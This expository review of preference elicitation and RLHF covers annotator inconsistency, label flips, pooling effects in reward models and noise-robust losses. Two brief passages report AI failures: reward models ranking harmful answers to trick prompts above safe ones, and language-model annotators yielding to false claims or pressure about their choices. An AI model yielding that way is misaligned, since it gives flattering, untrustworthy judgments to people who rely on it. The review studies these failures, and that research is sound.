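People's choices can also show what they want. Suppose our flat-hunter rents a flat for £900 that is 50 minutes from work. They turned down one that was 30 minutes closer for £150 more, so saving a minute of travel is worth less than £5 to them. They also turned down one that was 10 minutes further away and only £20 cheaper, so saving a minute is worth more than £2. This one choice puts the value of a minute between £2 and £5, provided the flat-hunter knew about all three flats.

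Hwang and colleagues compared demonstrations, choices and written instructions as sources of weights. They trained a simulated robot to search houses for an object under any weighting of five objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. From a demonstration, they inferred the weights that would have made the robot most likely to act as the person did. For written instructions, they described the objectives to ChatGPT and asked it for the weights. They then measured how similar the results were to weights experts had designed for five scenarios, such as moving quietly at night. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of weights have the same proportions.

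| Source of the weights | Amount | Similarity to experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 |
| Choices between single behaviours | 50 | 0.36 |
| Choices between single behaviours | 500 | 0.90 |
| Choices between groups of two behaviours | 25 | 0.94 |
| Written instruction | 1 | 0.48 to 0.61 |

As a baseline, five equal weights score at least 0.45 on this measure (cosine similarity), whatever the experts' weights are. So inferring weights from 50 ordinary choices did worse than asking nothing and weighting all the objectives equally. If an expert divides the weight evenly between two objectives, equal weights score 0.63, slightly better than the best result from written instructions.

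The group comparisons worked better for much the same reason as the easy questions did. Both behaviours in a group came from the same weights, so people could see more clearly how the groups differed.

The methods ranked differently when people judged the robot's behaviour instead of its weights. People saw two behaviours, one of them produced for a given scenario, and picked the one that suited that scenario better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They picked the intended behaviour 65% of the time when its weights came from 25 group comparisons, 60% when they came from written instructions, 56% from a demonstration and 55% from 50 ordinary choices.

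The ChatGPT results date from 2023, but Zilberstein and colleagues ran a related test with newer language models. Thirteen of their participants had explained some of their choices in writing. Given these explanations and the participants' earlier answers, the best model predicted 73.1% of each participant's ten final answers on average, compared with 82.3% for the fitted linear weights. When the models were also given those weights, the best result rose to 79.2%, four answers out of 130 below the weights alone. So an explanation may not add much once a person has made 40 well-chosen comparisons. It is likely to be more useful at the start, when the analyst has no choices to go on. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) similarly combines demonstrations with comparisons.

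### One set of weights per person

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume each person's preferences are linear and constant over time. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) allows nonlinear preferences over single attributes, but assumes that each person has one true utility function (a rule that scores every option) and never answers wrongly.

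The reasons for assuming linearity are partly practical. According to *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), researchers can learn non-linear preferences, but the software that searches for the best option often can't use them. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that if researchers know only that people want more of each objective, the number of comparisons needed to find the best option can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

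Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, do not assume that the utility function is linear. They use a Gaussian process, which estimates a flexible curve and how uncertain it is at each point. When a user contradicts an earlier answer, they keep both answers, and they report that deleting such contradictions made no significant difference. They still assume that all the answers come from one true utility function plus random noise.

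If the flat-hunter would pay £3 a minute in one session and £5 in the next, a model fitted to both will produce an estimate near £4, which is wrong for both sessions. An analyst can notice the change only if the dataset records when the person gave each answer.

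## How consistent are the labels that people give AI systems?

In datasets for training language models, an annotator rarely compares the same pair of answers twice, so the data can't show whether anyone's preferences changed. When two annotators choose different answers, the labels alone don't show why.

People can label the same pair of answers differently for several reasons. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have lost their job. One answer lists the benefits they can claim, and another offers sympathy. Ana prefers the list and Ben prefers the sympathy. Ana might have chosen the sympathetic answer on another day. Or the instructions might ask for the more "helpful" answer, which Ana takes to mean informative and Ben takes to mean supportive, although both would want the list if they lost their own jobs. Or they might want different things from a chatbot.

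The remedy for inconsistent labels depends on the cause. If annotators contradict themselves, developers can collect more labels for each pair. If they interpret "helpful" differently, developers need clearer instructions. If they want different things, no single answer will suit all of them.

### The same person, asked again

People with the same preferences can seem to disagree if they answer inconsistently. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical preferences, but each gives the opposite of their usual answer 20% of the time. They agree when both give their usual answer (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both depart from it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which is 68% of the time. An agreement rate of 68% therefore doesn't show that two people want different things.

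*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that people who judged pairs of answers again after three days chose the same answer 68% of the time. Each pair answered a question the participant had once asked ChatGPT, and one of the two answers drew on personal information about them. Ten people repeated their judgments, covering 75 pairs. They made the same choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

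Some of the changes may have been to ties, because people could say that the two answers were about the same, as they did for 18% of pairs in the main dataset. With that many ties, someone answering at random the second time would repeat their first choice 41% of the time. So even the slight preferences probably contained some information, though the estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people.

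Asking the same person twice doesn't show whether different people understand the question in the same way. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two answers were in form and in meaning. Each annotator's ratings were stable when a pair came back later in reverse order, but annotators agreed much less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61 between annotators for form and only 0.33 for meaning. Because these were judgements of similarity, not preferences, the most likely explanation is that each person had a settled but different idea of what counts as the same meaning.

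### How often annotators agree

How often annotators agree depends heavily on the task. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators decided whether a user's stated preference applied to a situation, and they agreed on 99% of 400 cases. Annotators agree less often when they have to choose the better of two answers. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers, compared with 60% to 75% in other work.

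Many researchers report Cohen's kappa instead of a percentage:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa can be low even when people agree on almost every item. In another check for *PairPref*, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0, because two people who accept items that often would agree at the same rate by chance.

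Ties also lower measured agreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and reached an alpha of 0.47, after the researchers left out a sixth who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% agreement if each side wins equally often. Some annotators may call a tie where others pick a side on a hunch. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), even trained annotators struggled to decide confidently which answer was better in some pairs.

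*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for stronger disagreements in two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. It left out pairs where every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Annotators still disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

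The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and listed possible causes, often more than one for each pair. In 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, the answers differed in how much detail they gave. The request was ambiguous in 20% and 22%, respectively, and an answer contained errors in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect people's tastes, not mistakes. But most pairs of answers differ in length, whether or not the length caused a disagreement. Each label came from a different annotator, so the data can't show how many people would have contradicted themselves.

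Developers sometimes deliberately let annotators decide what the criteria mean. Anthropic largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about "helpfulness" and "harmfulness", hoping that varied data would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared Anthropic's harmlessness data and another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, with 21 principles about helpfulness and avoiding harm. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge which answer each principle favoured.

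The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, so an annotator had to decide which mattered more. When no principle opposed the favoured answer, Anthropic's annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate was 14% to 20%, depending on whether annotators were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues overstate the case when they call these choices arbitrary, because the annotators weren't trying to apply the principles, which came from a separate project, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the answers.

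The average preference of a large group can be stable even if individual labels aren't. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in a chatbot's answers. The average preferences in two random halves of the labels matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. But a pair of answers in a training dataset may have only a few labels, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most annotators share.

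### Labels without a preference behind them

Some people may have no preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave answers that looked random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many of the labels used in RLHF have the same problem. They searched two datasets for annotators who had given different scores to similar material. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built the first, PRISM, from 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. In the second, *PluriHarms*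 (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if one annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

They then examined 44 of the PRISM cases in which an annotator had given different scores to the same answer from the same model, and sorted them into four types.

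| Type of response | What it means | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference to report | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the question got 47 and 1 | 4 |
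| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, in this case an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, fix the task that produced the artefacts, and interpret constructed preferences cautiously. They would train on genuine preferences even when people disagree.

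The examples don't show how common each type is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these contradictions, not 57% of labels. The classification also depended on the topic of the conversation. The researchers assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a reply to a greeting, which helps explain why they classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

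Some of the scores may also have been given on the same occasion. After the opening question, PRISM showed people two answers at a time from the same model, and these could be identical. The annotator who wrote the remark about insurrections is unlikely to have typed exactly the same sentence in two conversations. More likely, they saw two identical replies side by side and gave them different scores. That would be odd, but it wouldn't show that a preference had changed over time.

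### What counts as the same question

The larger counts have a similar problem. In PRISM, the software selected pairs by comparing the prompts, not the answers people scored. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer. In the rest, the annotator may have had good reason to give different scores.

An appendix to the paper repeats the count with the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opens with up to four answers to one question, which makes up to 48,066 pairs of answers. The larger count may therefore consist mostly of different answers to the same question, which people were supposed to tell apart.

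The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked about younger children. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also thought was more harmful.

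The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. The two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Both prompts in one pair were requests for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor. The first mentioned overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the second mentioned changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator scored the first 100 for harmfulness and the second 0. The average scores were 80 and 65, so the effect of the wording doesn't seem to have been limited to a few careless annotators. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't.

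### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts.

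Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm and 20 to every prompt about privacy counts as very consistent under Ghafouri and colleagues' measure. They would count as less consistent if they gave a lower score to a self-harm prompt from someone who wanted to avoid the risks, even though Ghafouri and colleagues treat that distinction as correct in their analysis of paired prompts. The measure may therefore give lower consistency scores to people who read carefully.

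The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. To imitate a small dataset, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these changes, 28 out of 150, whereas filtering out the less consistent half changed only 11% of the verdicts.

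Using only a random half of the annotators would probably have changed some verdicts too, especially since PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts that divide people. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would have changed that way. They acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether filtering improves a reward model. Filtering could just make the model stricter if it removes the more lenient annotators.

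Their practical advice is better supported than their estimates. They recommend giving each annotator 5% to 8% of the items twice, preferably in different sessions. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent people in advance, because age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

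### Ratings against comparisons

The form of the question can also change a label. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings of single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. If one answer gets a 5 and another a 4, the first should also win the direct comparison. Across 500 human comparisons, the two methods gave different results about 59% of the time. (The text of the paper says 58%, but its tables give that figure for GPT-3.5, an older language model that did the same task.)

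| Result of the two methods | Share of 500 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie both times | 40.6% |
| A tie with one method and a winner with the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

About three-quarters of the disagreement involved a tie, partly because two answers can both deserve a 5 on the scale even if one is slightly better. But when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

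Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the method, and they give examples in which people seem to have valued different qualities when rating and when choosing. But people also disagreed when the method stayed the same. Agreement between one annotator's choices and the majority of three others was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and choices was 63.1%. Changing the method therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator, and much of the 59% may not be caused by the change of method.

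Later research gives a clearer reason to prefer comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged aesthetic quality both by comparing pairs and by giving ratings. Their rankings matched the group's more closely when they compared pairs, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, than when they gave ratings, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.87. The experts also used the rating scale differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. A score of 3 could therefore be high praise from one expert and mild criticism from another.

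People can be inconsistent even when they are only comparing two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that qualified people contradicted themselves on difficult pairs, and sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings for PRISM partly for this reason, although they accepted that the scores would be noisier and harder to compare between people.

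### Training people to fit the model

Developers usually respond to inconsistent labels by changing the model that learns from them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the labels instead in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They use "preference model" to mean an assumption about how people choose based on what they value, and they tested whether people could learn to choose as the designer had assumed.

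Participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle gains 50 points for reaching its destination and 1 for each coin, and loses 1 for each move. Suppose that in one clip it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In a second clip, it makes three moves straight towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Someone who judges how well the vehicle is driving prefers the second clip, but most RLHF methods assume that people add up the points in each clip, which would lead them to prefer the first.

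In an experiment with about 40 people per group, people who were shown each clip's total points chose by points more often, and people who were shown a measure of how far the driving fell short of the best possible chose by that shortfall more often. Training people to calculate either quantity also made them choose by it more often, with ten people per group. When people then moved to a different game, those trained to add up points kept doing so, but training in the harder calculation, the shortfall, had no detectable effect.

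Changing the question people were asked had smaller effects. Some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and this moved them towards adding up points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, one question was meant to encourage a third way of choosing, but it moved people significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. These experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so they could easily have missed small effects.

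Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. This is plausible in the game, because the researchers had taught everyone the point values, so they could check the labels against a known answer. In eight of ten comparisons, the influenced labels led to reward functions that produced good driving more often. In one of the other two, training people to add up points made the results worse.

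No one tells the annotators, Ana and Ben, how many points sympathy and information are worth. If a developer trains them to put information first, Ana may learn to report a view she already held, while Ben adopts one he didn't have. Both will then fit the developer's model better, so the developer can't tell from the better fit whether training made the labels a more accurate measure of their preferences or changed the preferences themselves. The developer may not mind if it wants annotators to apply its policy, but the labels then record that policy rather than what Ben would want after losing his job.

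Rewording a question can also change what it measures without changing anyone's preferences. For example, someone can truthfully choose a winning lottery ticket over no ticket when asked which outcome is better, but choose no ticket when asked which decision is better, because buying a ticket may be a bad decision even if it wins. To find out whether training had changed people's preferences, a researcher could ask them some weeks later, without instructions, which answers they would want for themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test this, and their participants started with no preferences of their own about the delivery vehicle.

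## What do inconsistent labels do to the model trained on them?

Some labels in any preference dataset are the opposite of what the annotator would usually choose. If these errors are random, they make the data less informative, and a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. If they are biased in one direction, more labels only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong weights.

### Random flips

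Suppose our flat-hunter would choose the nearer of two flats 70% of the time, but one label in five comes out reversed, perhaps because they clicked the wrong button. The nearer flat then gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the labels. Its lead over an even split has fallen from 20 percentage points to 12. In general, if each label flips with probability η,

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2η) × (true share − ½)

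With n labels, the observed share choosing one option has a standard error of about 1 ÷ (2√n) when the choice is fairly close. If each label is flipped with probability η, the developer recovers the true lead by dividing the observed lead by 1 − 2η, which enlarges the standard error by the same factor. Because standard errors shrink only with the square root of n, restoring the original precision takes 1 ÷ (1 − 2η)² times as many labels.

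| Flip rate | Signal left | Labels needed | To match 1,000 clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 1,563 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 2,778 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 6,250 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 25,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | – |

The calculation assumes that labels flip independently, that every pair has the same flip rate, and that the developer knows this rate. It also understates how many extra labels are needed when a person usually picks the same option. If the flat-hunter would pick the nearer flat 90% of the time, a flip rate of 10% multiplies the labels needed by 2.6, not 1.6.

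*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) derives the same growth for a classifier that learns from randomly flipped labels, and proves that no other classifier can improve on it. A simple majority vote does not avoid this growth, because the number of votes needed for each item grows by the same factor, according to *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019).

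Reward models tolerate a lot of random labelling error when they have enough data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noiseless versions, and the results still followed the scaling trend predicted by theory, though slightly less closely. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a score of 0.757 on a standard benchmark when half the training labels were random, and 0.532, close to chance, when all of them were. A random label is right about half the time, so making half the labels random probably made only about 25% of them wrong.

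Random flips still distort the sizes of reward gaps, and more labels won't fix this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward lead of 3 means that people choose the better option 95% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, they appear to choose it 77% of the time, so the model learns a lead of 1.2. A lead of 1 shrinks to 0.57. The options stay in the right order, but the larger lead is now about twice the smaller one instead of three times.

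### Errors that lean one way

Suppose a property website prints commuting times in large red figures, and this leads our flat-hunter to choose as if saving a minute were worth £6 instead of their usual £4. If offered a flat that is 50 minutes closer for £250 more, they would take it 84% of the time on this website, compared with 16% normally.

The table shows where the estimated price of a minute would usually fall (within two standard errors) if the analyst asks well-chosen questions about saving 50 minutes.

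| Labels | No errors | 20% random flips | Red figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £3.76 to £4.24 | £3.60 to £4.40 | £5.76 to £6.24 |
| 10,000 | £3.98 to £4.02 | £3.96 to £4.04 | £5.98 to £6.02 |

With 100 times as many labels, the analyst whose labels contain random flips estimates close to £4. The analyst whose website uses red figures becomes almost certain of £6, and nothing in the answers looks wrong, because the flat-hunter is choosing consistently.

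The overall flip rate is a poor measure of this damage. If most questions test prices far from £4 to £6, the red figures will change few labels, but they will reverse the flat-hunter's usual choice on the pairs that determine the weight. When more than half the labels are flipped, a model learns the opposite of the true preference. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves that a learner trained with 84% of its labels flipped is, on average, wrong as often as one trained with 16% flipped is right.

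### One score for people who want different things

Pooling annotators' labels can also produce a lasting error even when every annotator is consistent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which criterion they had in mind. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

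Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the trained rewards rank options by their average win rates. Training adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted average, so it must also have a higher actual average. The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly drawn pairs, and a reward for each option that training can set independently of the others.

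In the example of the lost job, suppose the chatbot can give the list of benefits, the sympathetic answer, or a mixed answer that opens with a kind sentence and then gives the list. Suppose also that 60% of the annotators are like Ana and rank the plain list first, the mixed answer second and the sympathetic answer last. The other 40% are like Ben and rank the mixed answer first, the sympathetic answer second and the plain list last.

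| Share who prefer this answer | To the list | To the mixed answer | To sympathy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Sympathy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the list to each of the other answers, but the mixed answer has the highest average, so it gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer the mixed answer to the list, but only 40% do. More labels won't correct this, because the model predicts 58% even with unlimited data.

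If the developer had left out the sympathetic answer, the list would have won. Including it makes the mixed answer win, even though everyone thinks the sympathetic answer is worse than the mixed one. A decoy flat can similarly make a flat like it look better, but the decoy changed people's choices. Here the choices stay the same, and the effect comes entirely from pooling them. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, and that adding near-copies can change the learned rewards. In this example, more versions of the sympathetic answer would raise the mixed answer's average further.

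Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many other options each option beats. The list would then win. Neither result is obviously wrong, since the mixed answer is nobody's last choice, but which one wins depends on a step that looks like data cleaning.

Pooling can also fail a minority with a lot at stake, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. The chatbot learns from the majority's labels to mention the grants less. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the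 average benefit from comparisons alone. Pooling does rank the options correctly if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each one, as it might if annotators were merely careless.

They also tested for the problem on Anthropic's dataset, where annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each part and one on both together, then used the models to score answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 52% of these prompts. The model trained on harmlessness did so for 4%, and the combined model for 25%.

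Real reward models are even less predictable than the Borda result suggests, because they can't adjust each answer's reward separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank B above A even if every annotator prefers A. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, so the best overall fit may misrank a pair that has little influence on it.

### Annotators who missed a swap

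Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's dataset and explained half their choices in writing. For four of these explanations, the page showed the answer the person had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed them the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and they praised it as "specific and accurate".

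An unnoticed swap doesn't prove that the original choice was unstable. The page showed one answer without its label or the alternative, so participants may have forgotten the wording or trusted the page. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the explanation fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that some of the reason for the choice had survived. In another 42, it fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Wu didn't ask anyone to make the same choice again, so the 91% is not a flip rate, and normal annotation doesn't involve secret swaps. Studies that repeat the question, like those in the last section, measure instability more directly.

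Participants in the experiment agreed with the labels already in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time. Whatever the reason, a single label is a weak predictor of what the next person will prefer.

Using language models as annotators would not have solved the problem. When Wu calmly and falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer, nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but insisted that the other answer was much better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. All 15 are now older models.

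### Flipping the labels on purpose

Wu also trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Before training, Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Wu then checked how often each model agreed with the unflipped labels on 8,552 other pairs.

The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage at 10% or 20%, but the model trained with 10% of labels flipped ranked 11% of pairs differently from the model trained without flips. With 30% flipped, the figure was 20%.

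Accuracy is an insensitive measure partly because the test labels contain errors too. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators on about 63% of pairs. Two people with identical preferences would agree about that often if each chose against those preferences about a quarter of the time. If the test labels are wrong that often, the earlier formula implies that measured differences in accuracy are half the true ones, so the measured fall of 4.5 points could be a true fall of about nine.

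Wu puts more emphasis on the reward margin, which is how much higher the preferred answer scores than the other, on average. In fitted curves, the margin halves when 16% of labels are flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. This is weaker evidence of harm, because random flips shrink the gaps between rewards even when the model still ranks the answers correctly. A smaller margin can still matter in reinforcement learning, where training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

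The effect depended heavily on which labels Wu flipped. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the widest margins, both models kept most of their signal. Flipping the 30% with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. The smaller model then ranked 40% of pairs differently from the clean one, close to the 44% when Wu flipped half of all labels at random. People are most likely to waver on close pairs, so Wu concludes that realistic errors do more harm than random ones. But Wu flipped every close pair, whereas someone who can't decide would flip about half of them. The experiment is closer to the red figures, which push all the close choices the same way, than to ordinary indecision.

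Finally, Wu tested how well reward models trained on flipped labels select answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored the selections. Selecting with the clean model raised the score by 0.335 over a random answer. Selecting with the model trained on 50% flips brought no improvement, although that model's own scores for its selections kept rising as the number of answers grew. It had learned to favour longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and reward. Flip rates below 50% also reduced the benefit of selection. The size of the clean model's gain is hard to interpret because the same model selected the answers and scored them.

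### Correcting the loss

During training, a model tries to reduce its loss, a number that is high when its prediction disagrees with the label. If the developer knows the flip rate, they can replace the usual loss with

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss on the label as given − η × loss on the reversed label] ÷ (1 − 2η)

To see why this works, let A be the loss on the correct label and B the loss on its opposite. The expression in square brackets equals (1 − η)A − ηB when the given label is correct, which has probability 1 − η, and (1 − η)B − ηA when it is wrong, which has probability η. On average the B terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2η)A. Dividing by 1 − 2η gives A, the loss the model would have had with clean labels.

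*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies this correction to direct preference optimisation. The correction removes the distortion that makes a lead of 3 look like 1.2, but inconsistent labels still increase the amount of data needed. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) uses the same correction, and the number of comparisons it needs grows with 1 ÷ (1 − 2η)².

The correction also needs the right flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real datasets, but a single rate can't be right for both easy and close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls learning from errors that vary between examples an open challenge. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports tests in which some labels were flipped according to the answers' length, to create a bias towards shorter answers. When 20% or more of the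 labels were flipped this way, a method that explicitly allows for noise did worse than ordinary direct preference optimisation.

### A loss that tolerates unequal flip rates

Muslimani and colleagues, who had asked practitioners to set the weights for landing a spacecraft, propose a loss that doesn't require the flip rate. For each pair, their Soft-TAC loss is

1 − tanh(α × (reward of the labelled winner − reward of the labelled loser))

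where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 and α controls its steepness. When α is very large, the loss is 0 if the model ranks the pair as labelled and 2 if it doesn't. The losses on the two possible labels therefore always add up to 2. If L is the loss on the correct label, the average loss with flips is

(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)L

As long as η is below one half, this is lowest when L is 0. A reward function that ranks every pair correctly therefore has the lowest possible average loss, even if some pairs have much higher flip rates than others.

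The theorem assumes that the model can learn such a reward function and that α grows without limit. It also concerns the average over unlimited data, so it doesn't show that a small, noisy dataset is enough. It doesn't cover the red figures, because they raise the flip rate above one half for some pairs. And if Ana and Ben want different answers, there is no single correct label to recover.

The experiments offer only modest support. Spacecraft trained with Soft-TAC on 148 choices by one expert landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual loss, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two other simulated tasks, with ratings from six or seven people, showed no significant difference either. Soft-TAC did clearly better in a racing game, with average laps of 271 seconds instead of 278, but the researchers had computed those labels from lap times, so human inconsistency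 can't explain the result. The usual loss did worse because its reward function couldn't fit some of the pairs.

### Modelling the annotators

Another approach is to record who gave each label. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward lead in the Bradley–Terry formula by the annotator's reliability, β. Someone with a β of 0 answers at random, and their labels have no influence on the rewards. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates the reliabilities and the rewards together. This reduces the damage from careless annotators, but it assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences. If most annotators resemble Ana, the model may treat Ben's settled preference for sympathy as unreliability and discount it.

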